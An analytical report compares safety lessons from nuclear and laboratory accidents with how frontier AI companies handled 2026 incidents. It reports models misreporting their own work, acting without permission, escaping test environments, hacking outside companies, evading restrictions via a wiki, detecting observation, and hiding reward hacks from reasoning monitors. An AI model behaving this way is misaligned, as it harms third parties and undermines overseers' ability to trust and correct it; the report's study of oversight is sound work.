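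The designers misjudged the fuel, a lithium compound that was new to these tests. About 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, which they knew would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily. They expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute almost nothing, but it also produced tritium in the explosion.

The CDC's anthrax team could have found its answer in a published paper, while Bravo's designers were working at the limit of existing knowledge. The designers could still have prepared for being wrong, because a wide enough safety zone protects people whatever the reason for the error. However, the necessary width is much easier to judge after the test.

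### Which organizational factors have the best support

For some factors, the evidence includes what happened after an organization changed something, but for others it is mainly what investigators concluded after an accident.

| Rank | Factor | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| | **Backed by a before-and-after change** | | |
| 1 | Distance and shielding | Los Alamos physicists kept making errors after 1947, but remote operation protected them | Few accidents, and people can walk past the barrier |
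| 2 | Safe vessel shapes | Later accidents at two Soviet sites happened where the new vessels gave no protection | Specialists and rules arrived in the same years |
| 3 | Dedicated safety specialists | The fall in plant accidents | Hard to separate from the new vessels |
| 4 | Written standards, training and audits | The plants, SUBSAFE and hospital hand hygiene | Several changes at once, and some gains fade |
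| | **Named mainly in hindsight** | | |
| 5 | Passing on and acting on warnings | Dated records at OpenAI and Birmingham | Nobody counted the false alarms |
| 6 | Independence of safety staff | SUBSAFE's division of authority | The safety office became independent only in 1985 |
| 7 | Outside inspection | Missing at Wood River Junction | Inspectors visited Birmingham and approved it |
| 8 | Freedom from production pressure | Most plant accidents came at the height of the Cold War | Los Alamos had a near miss in 2011 without time pressure |
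| 9 | Stop-work authority | Nobody stopped Slotin | Unknown in most cases |

Safety climate ranks between the two groups because the evidence for it comes from surveys that included workers who had not had accidents. A low rank means weak evidence, but the factor may still have a large effect.

The safety record of transport is another reason to put physical barriers first. McLaughlin and colleagues report no criticality accidents during transport, where regulations require layers of protection that would be impractical in a plant. But moving a closed container is much simpler than processing a solution, which may explain much of the difference.

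A rival explanation for the plants' improvement is financial. The American Nuclear Society notes that since the mid-1970s a criticality accident has tended to close a plant for a very long time, sometimes permanently. This gives owners a strong reason to prevent accidents and may have helped keep the accident rate low, but it cannot explain why the rate began to fall about a decade earlier.

Access to specialists ranks above their independence because plants could get expert help without giving the experts a separate chain of command. Los Alamos kept criticality safety inside the group that ran critical experiments until 1980. By then the American accident rate had already fallen, and the last accident at an American plant had happened two years earlier.

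The effect of inspection is hard to judge because the quality of inspectors varies so much. When the tanks at Novosibirsk went critical in 1997, the regulators did not know that the plant had changed its criticality limits 13 years earlier. Better inspectors might have prevented that accident, but no organization in these cases improved its inspections while changing little else.

The evidence on stop-work authority would be the easiest to improve. Organizations could record every halt, including who called it and what specialists found afterwards, as inspectors did for the pause at Los Alamos in June 2026.

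## How frontier AI companies organize safety, and how far the history applies

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before its planned October debut. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, and that major developers rarely drop a release on safety grounds.

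Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the Astra model did worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI shelved the model even though the company had described it as state of the art in areas including software engineering and cybersecurity, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

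The decision is good evidence that OpenAI can put test results ahead of a launch date. It is weaker evidence that the company has an independent safety authority, because it is unclear whether Jain's team could have stopped the release if the chief executive, Sam Altman, had wanted it. Safety and business interests also partly coincided, since customers have little use for a model that misreports its own work. A model that endangered only outsiders would be a harder test of the company's safety discipline, because there would be less commercial reason to delay it.

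A company that cancels a release still has the model, and an unreleased model did most of the attacking in the Hugging Face incident. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Promises and practice at five companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published frameworks that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. These frameworks are administrative controls that the companies write for themselves, so a company's conduct is better evidence than its promises. In the table, "unclear" means that the company's known conduct in 2026 is not enough to decide the point.

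| | Work stopped or delayed | Failures made public | Outsiders' role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One release, two pauses in training, some tests | Agents broke into other organizations' systems | METR studied the July incident by invitation |
| Anthropic | One training run delayed, some tests paused | Models hacked three companies during tests | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | A model hacked three companies during tests; a training error | External testers examined Gemini 4 Argon |
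| Meta | Unclear | Models hacked real systems during tests | Unclear |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for a second time in late September, after agents escaped again. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. PBS reports that both companies paused some evaluations after the summer's incidents. Most of these halts followed a failure, so they show that the companies can stop, but not how readily they would stop before one. It is also unclear whether safety staff at any of the five companies could order a halt on their own authority.

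xAI's row is not a clean record. A company that looks for failures and publishes them will appear worse in a table like this than one that does neither.

The failures in testing had ordinary causes. Anthropic acknowledged that its models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Moon (2026) reports in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* that Google's model got out because a testing partner had misconfigured the environment. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that companies often run models internally with safeguards off and too little adversarial testing. He thought this might have contributed to some of the incidents but did not say which.

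A company that writes its own limits can also change them when a product approaches them. In August OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, the only level at which its Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was by then rewriting the framework. A rewrite was probably justified, because the old version did not cover the July tests. But when the Novosibirsk fuel plant changed its criticality limits, its regulators did not learn of the change for 13 years, and an AI company's framework may have no outside regulator.

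### Anthropic's retreat from a promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company adopted a version that no longer required it to pause on its own. It argued that if it paused while less careful rivals continued, it would lose influence without making the world safer, and that some of the strongest safeguards would need action by governments or the whole industry.

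The argument may be correct, and many employees across the industry accept a similar one. But the old policy was meant to settle in advance when the company would stop, while the new one leaves more of that decision to managers at the time, when they will be under the most pressure. The Los Alamos physicists who stacked uranium plates in 1952 had a rule requiring a graph because their judgement on the day might be wrong.

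The new policy includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists some of Anthropic's highest-priority goals. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that it contained no goal for alignment, the work of making models do what people intend. Outsiders therefore have no published alignment target to hold the company to, though the omission does not show that Anthropic neglects the subject, since it employs alignment researchers.

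After Anthropic's stock market listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would not speed up training until it was confident enough in its models' safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*. He also promised not to yield to pressure from business or politicians. Spoken promises are easier to abandon than a written policy, and Anthropic had already changed its written policy.

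### Google's training error

Models such as Google's Gemini write out their reasoning before they answer. During reinforcement learning, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Models often find reward hacks, shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly. For example, a model might alter a test so its faulty code passes.

An obvious remedy is to subtract points for shortcuts. But if the grader can read the model's reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and the second is often easier.

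*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) disclosed that Google had accidentally applied such a penalty to a model's reasoning. Cheng quotes Google's safety report, which gives figures for a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

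The model was also hacking more, because signs of reward hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, the figures work out as follows:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All reward hacks (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Hacking grew by about a quarter, and hacks that the reasoning did not mention roughly quadrupled. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

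Google also had a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, a comparison that most accident investigators lack. In that run the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

Researchers already knew about the hazard. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker advises putting as little pressure on reasoning as possible, because such pressure can teach a model to trick its grader. The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling "Thinking"*, an interview with a technical lead of the earlier Gemini 2.5, raised the same question and mentioned that OpenAI had argued against such training. Google's policy was not to penalize reasoning, but the run did so by accident. The remedy is therefore closer to an engineered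 control, in this case a grader built so that it never receives the reasoning, than to more knowledge.

The error matters beyond one small run because companies rely on reading models' reasoning to catch misbehavior, and penalizing that reasoning makes it a less reliable check. The Los Alamos group had a similar problem when it stacked uranium cubes without noticing that its neutron counter was off.

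Google deserves some credit for publishing an embarrassing mistake, though its earlier record was worse. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the customary document on a model's capabilities and limits, despite promising governments that it would publish such information. Google replied that it had tested the model before release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far more extensive, with sections on external testing, alignment and loss of control.

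### Staff who object

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was real but inadequate given the pressure on it. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

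More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some wanted to keep future models in-house, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

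OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. Both replies are about what the companies are willing to do, while Coxon's complaint was about whether their safety work could keep up.

People who talk to reporters are not a random sample of staff, so their number does not show how common these views are. Their motives also range from alarm to office politics. But Coxon gave up equity to speak. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before his shares would have vested, and he pointed out that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. His former colleagues would gain from one, and anyone waiting for shares to vest has a financial reason to stay quiet.

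A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects some of them. It requires the largest developers to give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and forbids retaliation against covered employees who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to certain people within the company. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so a researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, may not qualify. The law was also not written to protect a resignation letter posted on social media.

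These objections complicate the suspicion that brilliance makes people complacent. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers as leading the revolt inside their companies. Some of these experts are warning their employers and the public, whereas the experts in the room with Slotin stayed silent when he proposed his demonstration because they trusted him. But resigning does not stop an experiment, and it leaves the company without one of the people most likely to object to the next one.

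### Why the history should apply

The seven cases differ in physics and biology but share many human failures, such as hurry, misplaced confidence and unclear responsibility. These failures don't depend on the material being handled, and OpenAI's incident already fits the pattern.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares AI development with disasters such as Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl, and argues that insiders knew about the hazards beforehand but did not act on them. Kroll, Smart and colleagues list conditions they think technology workers will recognize, including constant rush, reluctance to hear bad news, weak internal controls and compliance for show. They consider it a mistake to treat AI as so new that safety has to be reinvented.

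One of their examples closely resembles the fatal accident at Sarov in 1997, where an expert trusted a design because it had worked before. Boeing told regulators that a flight control system was safe for the 737 MAX partly because it had worked on a military tanker, although the two versions differed in important ways. An AI company could make the same mistake by trusting safeguards because they worked on its last model.

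Kroll and colleagues draw their examples from famous disasters, so they cannot show how often the same conditions occur without a disaster. They also reject the question of whether AI itself could be a catastrophe, and focus on how present systems interact with organizations. Their argument is therefore stronger for the kind of failure that has already happened, such as a poorly monitored test, than for the danger that many frontier researchers fear most.

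### Why it may not

By the 1950s, criticality specialists understood their hazard well. They could reliably measure how close an assembly was to going critical, because plutonium emits the same neutrons whether or not anyone is measuring them. AI researchers have no comparable measurement. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by The New Voice of Ukraine, says models are increasingly good at detecting when they are being watched, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Even the AI tools that investigators used to review agents' records were "super, super unreliable," Chan said.

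This makes research skill matter more than it did in the plants, where operators could follow a table of safe pipe diameters without understanding the physics. No one can write such a table for an AI model much more capable than today's. Some of the people who spoke to Mills think the problem of controlling such models is solvable and others do not, but discipline can't help until someone solves it. The Castle Bravo test, which involved an unforeseen reaction, may be a better comparison than the plants.

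This argument is a reason to employ brilliant safety researchers, but not to trust brilliant people to take precautions that already exist. For example, monitoring a test of hacking agents in July 2026 required no new science.

The harm also falls on different people. A physicist who took a risk with a bomb core was usually in danger too, but when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other companies' computers, the people running the tests were in no danger. Self-interest will therefore probably do less to protect other people at AI companies than it did at Los Alamos.

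Pathogen laboratories are a closer match here, because an infection can spread to people who never chose the risk, as it did to Janet Parker. But AI agents can look for flaws in their containment, so a barrier that has held against one model may fail against its successor. By contrast, a pipe that was too narrow for a chain reaction in 1965 is still too narrow now.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She lists further differences that critics have raised: AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies do much of the work, digital systems are hard to detect, and experts disagree about the risks. Hatz argues that comparisons can be useful even where the two fields differ, because researchers can learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

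Many of the works she reviewed concern arms races and treaties rather than laboratory practice. In one of them, Stafford and colleagues modeled a technology race and found that investing in safety can increase the total risk if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. The Soviet plants' narrow vessels could not have had this effect because they slowed production, but better AI monitoring could if a company uses it to justify training faster.

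### Third-party audits

Outside inspectors can miss a lot when their visits are as short as the 1976 visit to Birmingham, or when their remit is as narrow as METR's at OpenAI.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits that would go much further. Auditors would see confidential records, interview staff and examine how a company makes safety decisions, including decisions about models it uses only internally. The proposal has four levels of assurance:

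| Level | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on what the company provides | Recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| 2 | More confidential access, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Greater assurance, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
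| 4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A level 2 inspection would probably have caught the main problems at Birmingham, because inspectors would have interviewed the student and checked the day book, and both would have contradicted Bedson's account. At OpenAI, an auditor could have asked in June whether anyone was monitoring the hacking tests.

AI companies usually pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. Findings go out of date within days or weeks as models change, so Brundage and colleagues want conclusions to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no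 longer hold.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies and could gain business from its recommendations. That does not make the proposal wrong. The paper offers design principles and lessons from other industries, but it does not test whether audited AI companies have fewer accidents.

Expertise is also scarce, and the people best able to judge a frontier model often work for a company that makes one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in September that AI companies were discussing auditing each other. Rivals have the skill and a motive to find faults, but they could be lenient because each would be audited in turn. The audits would also expose each company's secrets to its competitors.

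In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before release and support independent assessments. Government testers would still need companies to give them access, even though companies would not be paying them. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had a similar problem when the Energy Department refused its requests.

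### Reporting near misses

Companies could also warn each other by reporting near misses to a shared body. At present, outsiders sometimes find the evidence first. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) describes how researchers discovered 18,000 posts on the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. The agents, which were meant to have read-only access to the internet, had used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has since said it is working on a framework for when and how to share such cases. Clark is a cofounder of Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but the posts were public.

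A report can expose a company to lawsuits and reveal its weaknesses to attackers, so a shared system would need some confidentiality. It would also have to protect staff from punishment for honest mistakes, as the CDC's outside advisers recommended in 2015.

The reports would need to include the total number of training runs, so that readers could estimate how often escapes happen. If a company completes *n* runs without an escape, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 clean runs, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Runs with older models may also be weak evidence about the newest one. This is part of the reason near misses are useful, since they are more common than disasters and reveal a problem sooner.

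### A separate safety authority

An AI company's equivalent of the US Navy's technical authority for submarines would be a safety office whose approval is required for each large training run and which does not report to the people responsible for models or revenue. Kroll and colleagues recommend giving safety staff senior positions and rewarding people who are habitually critical, whom they call "curmudgeons".

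Such an office would take time and computing power. Constantin puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring alone at about 20%, and a rival that skips the monitoring can use that computing power for research. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce this disadvantage, which is one reason to put the authority in law instead of leaving it to each company.

A separate office could also lack expertise, as many CDC scientists thought theirs did. In AI, the relevant knowledge is newer and changes faster. The office would need researchers good enough to understand the newest models, the same people development teams most want to hire. Rotating staff between the office and the development teams would help with expertise, but someone who expects to return to a development team may hesitate to block its work.

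The evidence for independence is also modest. AI companies could improve it with little effort by recording both halts and refused requests to halt a run or release, along with who opposed each one. OpenAI could start doing this with GPT-6.1 Astra.
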